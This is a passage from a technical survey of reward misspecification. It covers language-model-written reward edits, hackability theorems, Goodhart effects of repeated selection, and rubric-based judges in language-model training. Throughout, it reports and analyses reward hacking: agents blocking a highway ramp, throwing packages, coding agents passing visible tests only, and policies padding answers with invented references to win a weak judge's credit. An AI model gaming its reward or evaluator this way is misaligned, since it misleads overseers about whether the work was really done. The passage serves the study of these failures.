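Wang and colleagues print another reward from the same task that pays for the same thing repeatedly. It gave the agent 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, each only once, but it also had a line like this:

```
if has_key and not door_open: reward += 0.01
```

Holding the key in front of a closed door earns about 1.0 over a long attempt, so an agent that hasn't discovered the goal yet earns four times as much by leaving the door shut as by opening it. If the agent knows that the goal is ten steps beyond the door, opening it earns only slightly more, about 1.10 compared with 1.0. The language model had also written a penalty of 0.02 a step for the last fifth of the attempt, but the discount shrinks it to about 0.01 in total, so it does little to discourage leaving the door shut. Agents succeeded 29% of the time in a trial run with this reward.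 They succeeded 67% of the time with the next version, which dropped the repeated bonus and added one for making progress across the grid.

An edit can also keep all the right components and get a weight wrong, as with the robot arm and the crockery. For a self-driving car that should arrive soon without weaving through traffic, the line might be:

```
reward = -commute_time - 0.01 * lane_changes
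```

If the weight should have been 1, the car can make a hundred lane changes for the price of one. Leaving out a requirement is the extreme version of this, since it sets the weight to zero:

```
reward = health + economy    # political cost left out
```

In other cases the reward measures something that normally goes along with the wanted result. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small example with a cleaning robot and a cheap sensor:

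```
reward = number of cells that do not look dirty
```

The robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. Osei wrote one policy by hand for each method and ran both on 20 random layouts. Covering scored 24.0 on the sensor and carrying scored 23.9, although covering disposed of no dirt and carrying disposed of an average of 3.6 units out of 4. An agent trained on the sensor's score, with some extra guidance towards dirt, scored 23 and delivered nothing to the bin. An agent that explores at random is much more likely to discover covering first, because covering takes one action and a delivery takes a sequence of correct ones.

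Some edits fail because the author of the code misunderstood a variable or a command:

```
if action == 0: reward += 0.05    # move up
```

In DoorKey, action 0 turns the agent to the left, and none of the actions means "up". This line would therefore reward the agent for spinning on the spot, and at a discount factor of 0.99, spinning forever would earn a discounted return of 5.0. Eureka's backwards distance formula for the robot hand probably came from a similar mistake.

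Finally, a component may be sensible only when another condition holds:

```
reward += 0.02 * closeness_to_goal    # should wait until the door is open
```

A wall separates the agent from the goal until the agent opens the door. With this line, the agent can collect reward by standing on the wrong side of the wall at the point nearest the goal, and it would have to walk away from that point to fetch the key. The two-hands condition in the humanoid's package task fixed a similar gap.

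These kinds overlap. The key-holding bonus is a repeated reward, but it would have been much less harmful if the agent had to be approaching the door to receive it.

### The mistakes language models make

Wang and colleagues read the reward functions that their language model had written in a single attempt and repeatedly found two mistakes. The first, which they call reward flooding, was a per-step reward so large in total that it outweighed the reward for finishing. The second was a misunderstanding of the environment or its interface, such as a wrong action code or a variable that didn't exist. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent, which wastes training time but doesn't open a loophole. Wang and colleagues don't report how many times each mistake occurred.

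A single bad reward can decide the outcome, though. In DoorKey-8×8, rewards written in one attempt led to an average success rate of 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so some worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. To separate the effect of the reward from the luck of training, Wang and colleagues trained agents on five rewards, using the same five random seeds for each. The choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success (with a 95% interval from 66% to 100%). In a harder corridor task, the choice of reward accounted for only about half, with a much wider interval.

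The mistakes also depend on the model and on what it knows about the environment. The 58.3% came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, working from a brief description. With a full list of actions and variables, and a warning against repeated bonuses, its average rose to 79.2%. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 5 reached 91.1% and DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 99.5%. On the corridor task, Haiku reached 52.1%, Opus 84.2% and DeepSeek 62.7%, so better models and better documentation still leave many bad rewards in harder tasks.

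With the full list, an automatic check found no invalid action codes or undocumented variables in any of the rewards the experiment used. But such a check would accept the line meant to reward "moving up", because 0 is a valid action code, even though it doesn't mean "up".

### Flaws that stay harmless until the agent improves

The flaw in the circling agent's reward appeared after a few thousand attempts in a small grid world, but other flaws take longer. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic experiments on this. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions, playing the Atari game Riverraid and giving insulin to a diabetic patient. They trained policies of different sizes on each faulty reward and scored them on the true reward. The largest policies had between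 a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

Pan and colleagues sorted the faults into three classes. Misweighting gives the right components the wrong weights. An ontological fault uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. A scope fault measures the right quantity in too small an area, as when a city monitors traffic only on highways and pushes the congestion onto local streets. Wrong weights and measurable stand-ins fit directly into these classes, and the paper also counts an omitted requirement, the political cost of COVID restrictions, as an ontological fault. Repeated bonuses, misread action codes and missing conditions have no obvious place. The classes describe what a designer chose to measure, so they work less well for code that computes something its author didn't mean.

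| Task | Fault in the reward | Class | Did the true reward fall in larger models? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
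| COVID | Penalty on health costs too small | Misweighting | No | – |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | – |
| Riverraid | Extra penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Only one of the four wrong weights did damage, compared with three of the four ontological faults. But nine hand-picked cases are too few to conclude that wrong weights are generally safer.

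The speed reward shows how a flaw can stay hidden. The agent controls some of the cars on a ramp that joins a highway, and the true aim is a short average commute. Small policies learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Suppose that 20 cars are driving at 30 metres per second and one more wants to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 28, the average speed is 28. If it stops on the ramp, the average is 20 × 30 ÷ 21 = 28.6. (These figures are invented, but Pan and colleagues describe this mechanism.) Stopping on the ramp earned a higher reward from the beginning, but only the larger policies learned to do it.

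A designer who extrapolated the true reward from small policies would have missed the change because it is so abrupt. A high correlation between the faulty reward and the true one also offers little protection. Pan and colleagues measured both rewards on the same attempts and found a positive correlation in most cases, including some where larger policies did worse by the true reward.

A "No" in the table covers only the model sizes that Pan and colleagues tried. In a separate test, they varied the length of training in Riverraid with a reward that put too little weight on smooth movement, apparently the same one as in the table. The true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued. The insulin case is disputable for a different reason. Larger policies reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits.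 Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they take expected cost as the true reward, but many patients would choose the safer treatment.

These policies were tiny by current standards, and later work on language models often finds the opposite trend. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that used several features together. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, though none eliminated the gap. Some of that gap is probably incompetence rather than gaming, since a weak model may simply fail to make its features work together. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports less reward hacking in larger models, but the largest, with 32 billion parameters, still hacked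 its reward 11.9% of the time under the better of two reward designs.

These results may differ because honest behaviour can earn the top score in some tasks but not in others. In *SpecBench*, a program that does everything the specification requires passes all the visible tests, so a strong model has little to gain by cheating. In the traffic task, no honest way of merging beats the blockade, and in DoorKey no route to the goal earns 2.0, so more skill makes matters worse. Difficulty also matters. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more often at Wordle and two other puzzles as the puzzles got harder.

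Sudden failures may also be more predictable than they seemed in 2022. *SimHack* (2026) forecasts when reward hacking will begin in a new training run, based on how it developed in earlier ones. The forecasts remained useful when the model size, learning rate or prompt order changed. But the method needs reference runs in which hacking has already happened, and a designer with a newly edited reward may not have any.

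### Why almost any edit can be gamed in principle

It would be convenient if there were a class of edits that could never reverse the order of two policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), proved that hardly any such edits exist. Their setting is an environment with finitely many states, all of them reachable, and finitely many actions, of which there are at least two. Rewards depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. J₁(π) is the average return of policy π under the reward R₁, and J₂(π) is its average return under R₂. The theorem needs four definitions:

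- R₁ and R₂ are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′). Otherwise they are unhackable.
- A reward is trivial on the set if every policy in it has the same average return.
- Two rewards are equivalent on the set if they put its policies in the same order.
- A set of policies is open if slightly changing the action probabilities of any policy in it, in any direction, always gives another policy in the set.

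The theorem applies to any such environment and any set of policies that contains an open set. If two rewards are unhackable relative to this set and neither is trivial on it, they are equivalent on it.

The set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions with fixed probabilities in each state, meets the condition. The set of policies within a fixed margin of the best possible proxy return and the set of nearly deterministic policies also meet it, though one might hope these smaller sets would be safe.

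Skalse and colleagues illustrate hackability with a robot that cleans a house. The owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and values them equally, but the proxy counts only the attic:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The first policy scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher for the owner, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy instead counts the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's order for any two of the eight policies in which the robot either always or never cleans each room. But the order can be reversed if the robot can also act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, with a probability of 0.6, scores 0.6 by both standards. One that cleans the attic with a probability of 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen scores lower on the proxy,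 at 0.5, but higher for the owner, at 1.5.

The reason is that average return is a weighted sum. Each action in each state contributes its reward multiplied by how often the policy takes it, with later visits discounted. If two rewards have weights that point in different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. Here the change is a little less attic and a lot more kitchen. An open set leaves room to make such a change, so the only escape is for the two rewards to agree completely or for one of them to be indifferent to everything. (Potential-based shaping escapes because it leaves the order of all policies unchanged.)

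R₁ can be the reward before an edit and R₂ the reward after it. Doubling every weight is harmless because it gives an equivalent reward. But if an edit changes the order of the stochastic policies and the new reward isn't trivial, it must reverse the order of some pair, not just break ties or add detail. The same is true when comparing the edited reward with what the designer wants, as long as a reward function of this kind can express what the designer wants.

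Asking whether an agent could game the reward is therefore a poor way to decide whether to accept an edit, because the answer is almost always yes both before and after the edit.

### From possible to likely

The theorem can mean little in practice, as the 0.005 bonus shows. An agent that finishes DoorKey on step 400 earns more than one that never finishes under the task's own reward, but about 0.0002 less once the bonus is added. The two rewards are therefore hackable in the formal sense, although an agent that can reach the goal quickly still earns far more by doing so. A bonus of 0.02 also makes the rewards hackable, and it makes never finishing the best policy.

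Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts behaviour that no agent is likely to find, such as that of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which would score badly on washing dishes and very well by human standards. They suggest weaker versions that would either ignore small differences in true return or count how many pairs of policies a proxy ranks in the wrong order. The second needs an estimate of which policies training is likely to produce, and nobody has a general way to get one. If the theorem extends to the more complicated environments that Pan and colleagues used, all nine of their faulty rewards would presumably count as hackable, but only five did damage as the policies grew.

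Restricting the set of policies can also remove the problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, every reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this needs an extra condition. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its discounted counts of how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so the result normally covers them. But it guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and the one a language model writes may not qualify. Agents that explore by acting at random also go outside the set of deterministic policies.

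A guarantee that covers fewer policies may be more useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only a trusted reference policy and the policy that scores highest under a repaired reward. Under the paper's assumptions, the highest-scoring policy earns at least as much true reward as the reference, so the repaired reward can't rank these two in the wrong order. It may still misrank many others, including any that training produces before it reaches the highest-scoring one.

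Skalse and colleagues are more worried about simple behaviour that scores well on the true reward but only modestly on the proxy. An agent may learn this behaviour early in training, which gives the designer a reason to trust the proxy, and then abandon it as it finds ways to score higher on the proxy. An outer loop that evaluates reward functions after short training runs is vulnerable to this because the runs may end before the true reward starts to fall.

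## How repeated selection moves a reward away from intent

Short training runs are only one reason a fitness score can be wrong. An agent may get lucky in training, the simulator may have a bug, or the success test may ignore how the agent got its result. The outer loop is an optimiser, like the inner loop, and it keeps whichever reward scores highest, whether the score comes from a real improvement or from one of these errors.

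### How much of the winning score is error

Suppose that the fitness F of a candidate reward is the sum of its true value V (how well the trained policy does what the designer wants) and an error X:

F = V + X

V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate picked at random therefore has an expected error of zero. F has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected fitness is 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Since V and X have the same variance, each contributes half of that on average.

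On the same assumptions, these are the expected figures for the winner when a search tries as many candidates as Eureka did in one round (16), one run (80) and all its runs on a task (400):

| Candidates | Fitness of the best | Its true value | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 80 | 3.43 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 400 | 4.20 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

This fitness function favours no candidate over another, but picking the highest score still produces an overestimate, which grows with the number of candidates. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, calls this effect "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

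Under these assumptions, the error's share of the winning score is Var(X) ÷ (Var(V) + Var(X)). An error with half the standard deviation of the true value therefore makes up a fifth of the score, and one with twice the standard deviation makes up four fifths. Equal shares are plausible, because in the corridor task that Wang and colleagues studied, the choice of reward accounted for only about half of the variation in success, and luck in training accounted for the rest.

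The designer can correct for luck simply by training a new agent on the winning reward and scoring that agent. The expected fitness then drops from 2.50 to 1.25, which is the true value. This test does not correct for a fault in the fitness function, because a function that counts a thrown package as a delivery will count the new agent's throws as deliveries too.

The true value in the table still rises, from 1.25 with 16 candidates to 2.10 with 400. The score increasingly overstates this value, but the behaviour is moving towards what the designer wants, so this isn't drift.

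In the table, every candidate is a fresh draw. That fits a single round, but in repeated editing each round starts from the last winner and inherits its error. Suppose each edit shifts the previous winner's true value and error by independent random amounts with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Five rounds of 16 candidates then produce a winner with a fitness of about 7.5. Half of that is error, more than twice as much as in the best of 80 fresh draws, and later rounds will remove it only by chance.

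### When more search makes the result worse

The true value keeps rising in these examples because of two assumptions: very large errors are extremely rare, and the error is independent of the true value.

Suppose instead that one candidate in 50 triggers a simulator bug that adds 20 to its fitness. Any candidate with the bug now beats all those without it. Among 16 candidates, there is a 28% chance that at least one has the bug, and the winner's true value averages 0.92. Among 80, the chance is 80% and the true value averages only 0.59, so a search five times as large gives a worse result. (With several hundred candidates the true value recovers somewhat, because the search can choose among many that have the bug.)

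More generally, this problem arises when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the selected candidate's score on the goal keeps rising as selection becomes stricter. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, that score rises at first and then falls back to the average of an unselected candidate.

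Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved similar results for broader classes of distributions. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, candidates that score above a very high threshold are on average no better than the rest. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper bound, stricter selection can raise the average true value without limit.

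In robot tasks, the fitness function is often a success rate between 0 and 1. This range limits how wrong it can be, so extreme errors are probably not the main danger. However, several candidates may reach 1, and the fitness function then cannot be used to pick the better behaved among them.

Error can also be negatively correlated with true value. With the box of crockery, a harder shove may reach the target more reliably but break more plates. Suppose V has a standard deviation of 1 as before, X has a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between them is −0.75. F then has exactly the same distribution as in the table, so someone who saw only the fitness scores could not tell this case from the harmless one. The best of 16 still scores 2.50 on average and the best of 80 still scores 3.43, but their true values now average −0.62 and −0.86, which is worse than picking a candidate at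 random.

A designer who watched a few policies might notice the problem, because fitness and true value disagree from the start. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a case where the problem is harder to notice, in which a user's taste shifts towards whatever a recommendation algorithm has already shown. The measure used to score the algorithm underestimated how easily the user's taste would shift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8, which most people would consider good. But the version that did best on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the true goal, while another version scored 56,539.

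Selection may achieve nothing even when errors are modest and average zero at every level of true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, excellent and terrible candidates get exact scores, while mediocre ones get scores with a random error. A very high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre candidate whose error happened to raise it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption that error is independent of true value, and in one of its cases a lighter-tailed error makes the goal fall faster. The designer therefore needs to know which candidates have errors, as well as how large the errors get.

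### Success and alignment on sixteen robot tasks

The package task from the first section comes from a larger experiment in which Lee and colleagues compared Eureka with their Reward Design Agent (RDA). They used 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and 4 tasks for a simulated humanoid: pushing an object, going through a door, delivering a package and making a basketball layup. They scored whether the robots finished their tasks separately from whether they followed the instructions.

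Eureka and RDA both used GPT-5, with the same instructions, training settings and computing budget. Each ran for five rounds, with four candidates per round on the tabletop tasks and eight on the humanoid tasks. Eureka's feedback was purely numerical, while RDA's also included a visual analysis of each subtask. In each round, RDA selected the candidate with the highest average subtask score.

Success comes from each benchmark's own pass-or-fail test. For alignment, GPT-4.1 rated five videos of each policy, four times each, on how accurately the robot followed the instruction. With three training runs per task, that makes 60 ratings. These are the averages:

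| Reward | Tabletop success | Tabletop alignment | Humanoid success | Humanoid alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Human-written, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Human-written, sparse | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

On the tabletop tasks, the two automatic methods did about equally well. Lee and colleagues suggest that numerical feedback is enough for short, simple tasks. One exception was lifting a peg upright, where Eureka's robot succeeded every time but scored only 0.46 for alignment. RDA was also the only method that ever plugged in a charger, but it did worse than Eureka at inserting a peg from the side.

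The package task shows most clearly that a robot can succeed at a task and still score low for alignment. Eureka's humanoid threw the package and delivered it in 95% of attempts, but scored only 0.29 for alignment. RDA's final humanoid delivered it every time and scored 0.67. An earlier RDA version, which leaned on the package, also had a success rate of 1 but scored only 0.30 for alignment. A loop that selected for success alone could not have ranked any later edit above that version, because its success rate was already at the maximum.

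These averages come from the end of each search, so they don't show whether alignment fell from round to round. They show that selecting for success can produce badly aligned behaviour, which is stronger evidence of a faulty fitness function than of drift.

### How far to trust the alignment scores

At least one of GPT-4.1's ratings looks wrong. In the basketball task, it gave RDA a perfect 1.00 even though RDA never made a basket and GPT-4.1 was told to give the top rating only to robots that achieve every goal. It gave Eureka's humanoid 0.50, though that humanoid made a basket in a third of its attempts. Without this task, the humanoid alignment figures are 0.60 for RDA and 0.46 for Eureka, so the gap shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

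The judge inside RDA's loop, GPT-5, has another weakness. It is instructed to support its scores with the values of the reward components at particular steps, but those values come from the same candidate reward it is helping to evaluate. If the code for hand contact is wrong, the judge gets wrong evidence about hand contact, although the images may reveal the mistake.

Lee and colleagues also added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time, on the charger and package tasks:

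| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Training continues from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Visual analysis added | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Subtasks added (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

They credit visual feedback with most of the gain in alignment, and the jump from 0.35 to 0.82 is too big to dismiss. But half of this test is the charger task, which Eureka never solved in the main experiment. A robot that can't insert a charger will score badly for alignment however well it behaves, so some of the gain is probably better performance. The test also doesn't separate the effect of seeing what went wrong from the effect of choosing winners by a different score.

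Some figures in the paper's text differ from its charts. For the human-written dense rewards on the humanoid tasks, the text lists scores of 0.25 for alignment and 0.08 for success. The charts show 0.16 and 0.05, which match the averages of the individual tasks. RDA's first full success with the package came in the second round according to the text, but in the first according to a caption. According to another caption, the human-written reward led to the package being delivered, although its success rate in the charts is zero. The paper also describes dividing ratings of 1 to 5 by five, which could never give a score below 0.2, but the charts have many scores below that. The comparison between RDA and Eureka doesn't depend on any of these points, but small differences in the scores deserve little weight.

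### Unnatural behaviour in a wider comparison

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods, including Eureka and RDA, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies, except under one method, which trained four. Two of the paper's authors then watched 257 clips of the resulting behaviour without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated whether the robot had completed the task and how natural its movement looked.

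The raters' completion ratings agreed well with the benchmark's score on simple robot-arm tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but the correlation was only 0.26 for a humanoid that had to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 humanoid clips earned more than 75% of the benchmark's success mark, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies earned similar scores by hopping backwards and rocking in place, so strange training results were not the only cause of the high scores. Most of the methods used this benchmark reward, with its loophole, to select their winners.

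In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

Using a model as the judge doesn't necessarily reduce errors on the best policies, which are the ones that compete to win a round. The paper compared ratings with benchmark scores and found that human raters were off by about 0.23 at every level of performance, while Claude Opus 5 was off by about 0.42 on the best policies. The sample is small and the uncertainty large, but errors concentrated among the top candidates lead selection to pick the wrong policy.

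The same researchers also searched for a better search method, trying 24 variants of RDA on four tasks until one beat RDA's benchmark score by about 0.2. This search adds a third loop around the other two, and the winning variant might have just been lucky on those four tasks. The researchers therefore left those tasks out of the final comparison. The new method and a closely related one still took the top two places, so luck didn't explain the lead. But on the humanoid and patient-care tasks, neither method consistently produced behaviour that was both successful and natural. Testing on new tasks can't reveal a fault that the scores for all the tasks share.

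### Racing with and without human comments

Some designers have no fitness function to begin with. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, wanted a car in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 to win races, follow the rules and show good sportsmanship, which is hard to express as a number. (The first author is Michel Ma, not the Ma who led the work on Eureka.)

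In each round, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, a filter based on earlier preferences discarded half, and the system trained an agent on each of the remaining five. GPT-4.1 compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and picked a winner. A researcher then watched the winner and wrote comments, which GPT-4o used in the next round. After four rounds, the system trained a final agent for five times as long.

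The team ran this ten times. They also ran a version in which a language model wrote the comments, and another with human comments but only one reward per round. An agent failed if it spent too long touching other cars or driving off the course. The team set each limit by training five copies of GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent with an expert-written reward, and taking the worst result among them.

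| Version | Agents within the limits | Agents that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One agent per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five agents per round, language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Michel Ma and colleagues say the average results without human comments were poor mainly because of agents that exceeded the limits. They also observed that successive rewards tended to diverge in performance without human grounding. The difference between ten and three is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between ten and eight easily could be.

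Selection can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 chose the winners both with and without human comments. It also chose fairly well, agreeing with people who knew the game 74% of the time, while they agreed with one another 79% of the time. The description of the winner's faults did change. The language model can use a comment such as "it cuts corners" to work out what to fix, whereas a comparison shows only that one agent is better than another, even if all five cut corners. This probably explains why human comments with no search kept more agents within the limits than a search without human comments.

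The result comes from one car on one track, and one of the authors wrote the comments. The limits are also proxies, since a driver can be unsporting without touching anyone, for example by blocking, and neither measure would detect it.

### People overfit and misdesign rewards too

Whether three acceptable racers in ten is a bad result depends on how well people would do by editing the rewards themselves. In Lee and colleagues' study, the human-written rewards did worse than both automatic methods, although the people who wrote them hadn't tuned them for that training setup. Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts, mostly doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the food-and-water grid.

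The standard algorithms could learn this task from the sparse reward, yet 97% of the experts added shaping. Of the 30 final rewards, 25 worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 still worked when they were in opposite corners, which is a 53% failure rate. One expert reasoned that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry and set the reward values accordingly. Under that reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever.

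Some experts also replaced a good reward with a worse one as they edited. Booth and colleagues later tested one expert's rewards with a standard algorithm called DDQN. An earlier reward kept the agent fed for about 28 of the 200 steps in an average episode, while the expert's final choice kept it fed for about one step in every five episodes. Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had earlier written a reward that clearly beat their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting because the final choice may still have been the best for the algorithm the expert was using.

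Their larger experiments suggest that such overfitting is hard to avoid. One reward kept a DDQN agent fed for about 46 steps per episode, but an agent trained on the same reward with A2C, another common algorithm, almost never ate. Even when only the discount factor or the learning rate changed, the correlation between the old and new rankings of rewards never exceeded 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

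An automatic loop should therefore be compared with an expert who has limited time and often gets the reward wrong, rather than with a perfect reward. The study used a small grid world and its participants included seven undergraduates, so it can't establish how often experts fail in general. People also try fewer candidates than an automatic loop does, and the experts tried about four rewards each. On the assumptions of the first table, the best of four has an expected error of 0.73, compared with 1.72 for the best of 80. Its expected true value is lower by the same amount, however, so trying fewer candidates is an advantage only if large errors are common or compete with true value.

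### When editing repairs a reward

Later versions of a reward are often better than the first draft, mainly because first drafts are often bad. The DoorKey rewards and RDA's package reward both improved with revision. In a Stanford project, refinement raised the correlation between reward and success from 0.28 to 0.87.

Repeated editing seems to help most when the task is hard and the candidates are few. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests this by running Eureka on ten robot-arm tasks, splitting a fixed number of candidates across rounds in different ways. With 16 candidates, the split made no clear difference on seven of the tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), writing all 16 at once did worse than spreading them over several rounds. With 80 candidates, a single round did about as well on average as five rounds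 of 16. A designer who can generate many first drafts may therefore not need to edit them, at least on tasks like these.

To show how far editing moved the rewards, the paper also measures the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's human-written one. This distance is 0 when two rewards favour the same best policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On the robot-arm tasks, most methods started at about 0.2, and no method's average rose by more than 0.06 over five rounds. The distance rose significantly in 10 of the 40 combinations of method and task and fell in 1. The changes are probably small partly because later rounds mostly adjust weights instead of restructuring the reward.

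These figures are evidence that repeated editing does not quickly move a reward far from the human-written one, but they do not measure drift from designer intent. The human-written reward is itself a proxy, and rewards closer to it did not score better overall. The comparison also used only situations that a competent policy encounters. A reward could contain a large loophole in situations that such a policy never visits, like the lagoon in CoastRunners, and its measured distance would hardly change.

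## Rubrics and reward models revised during language-model training

Some language-model tasks have a direct test of success. A program can be run against tests, much as a simulator can check whether a box came within 5 cm of its target. Medical answers, advice, explanations and research reports have no equivalent test, so the reward has to come from another model's assessment of the text. If someone edits that reward, there is no independent success rate to show whether the edit helped.

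### Two ways to score an answer

The older method uses a learned reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a model to predict which answer people prefer. Its output is a single number. The newer method uses a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that is often specific to one prompt. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the usual reward is

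reward = (total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total of the positive weights)

A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight.

Most of the experiments below train the policy with an algorithm called GRPO. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ (group standard deviation)

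A criterion therefore affects training only if some answers in the group meet it and others don't.

A rubric is a reward schema in ordinary language, with criteria as its components. Adding, rewording or reweighting a criterion is a reward edit. Replacing the judge is also an edit in effect, even though the rubric's wording stays the same. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared possible judges with a panel of three stronger models that decided by majority vote. On medical criteria, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel 92% of the time and Qwen3-30B-A3B only 62%. In nearly all of its errors, Qwen3-30B-A3B marked a criterion as met when the panel did not.

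### A criterion that pays for padding

Suppose the prompt asks why leaves turn yellow in autumn, and the policy writes two answers. One is three clear sentences long. The other makes the same points in 600 words, with nine references, and is hard to follow. Someone then adds a criterion for citing sources:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that chlorophyll breaks down | 5 | Yes | Yes |
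| Mentions the yellow pigments underneath | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Is easy to follow | 2 | Yes | No |
| **Reward before the edit** | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Cites sources (new) | 4 | No | Yes |
| **Reward after the edit** | | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Training now favours the padded answer. Any weight above 2 for the new criterion would have the same effect, because the padded answer loses only 2 points for being hard to follow. A short answer with one good source would score 1.00, so the policy can get full marks without padding or made-up sources. But if the judge is given only the text, nine invented references get the same 4 points as one real one, and inventing them is easier.

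The edit also reduces the share of the reward given to criteria it left unchanged. The chlorophyll explanation drops from half of the available reward to 36%, so an answer that omits it but meets every other criterion now scores 0.64 instead of 0.50. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of weighted sums, since a policy can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. *RARE* (2026) limits the dilution by fixing the number of criteria and their maximum scores, so a new criterion has to replace an old one.

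Adding a criterion with a weight of −3 for irrelevant material would lower the padded answer's score to 0.64, below the short one's, but somebody has to think of adding it. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. They suggest that it is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a model-written rubric that checks only the name of a capital city, so an answer with the right capital and another factual error gets full marks.

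### How much gaming a fixed rubric allows

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they calculated what they call the exploitation rate, which is the share, by weight, of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three members of a stronger panel rejected.

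| Judge during training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

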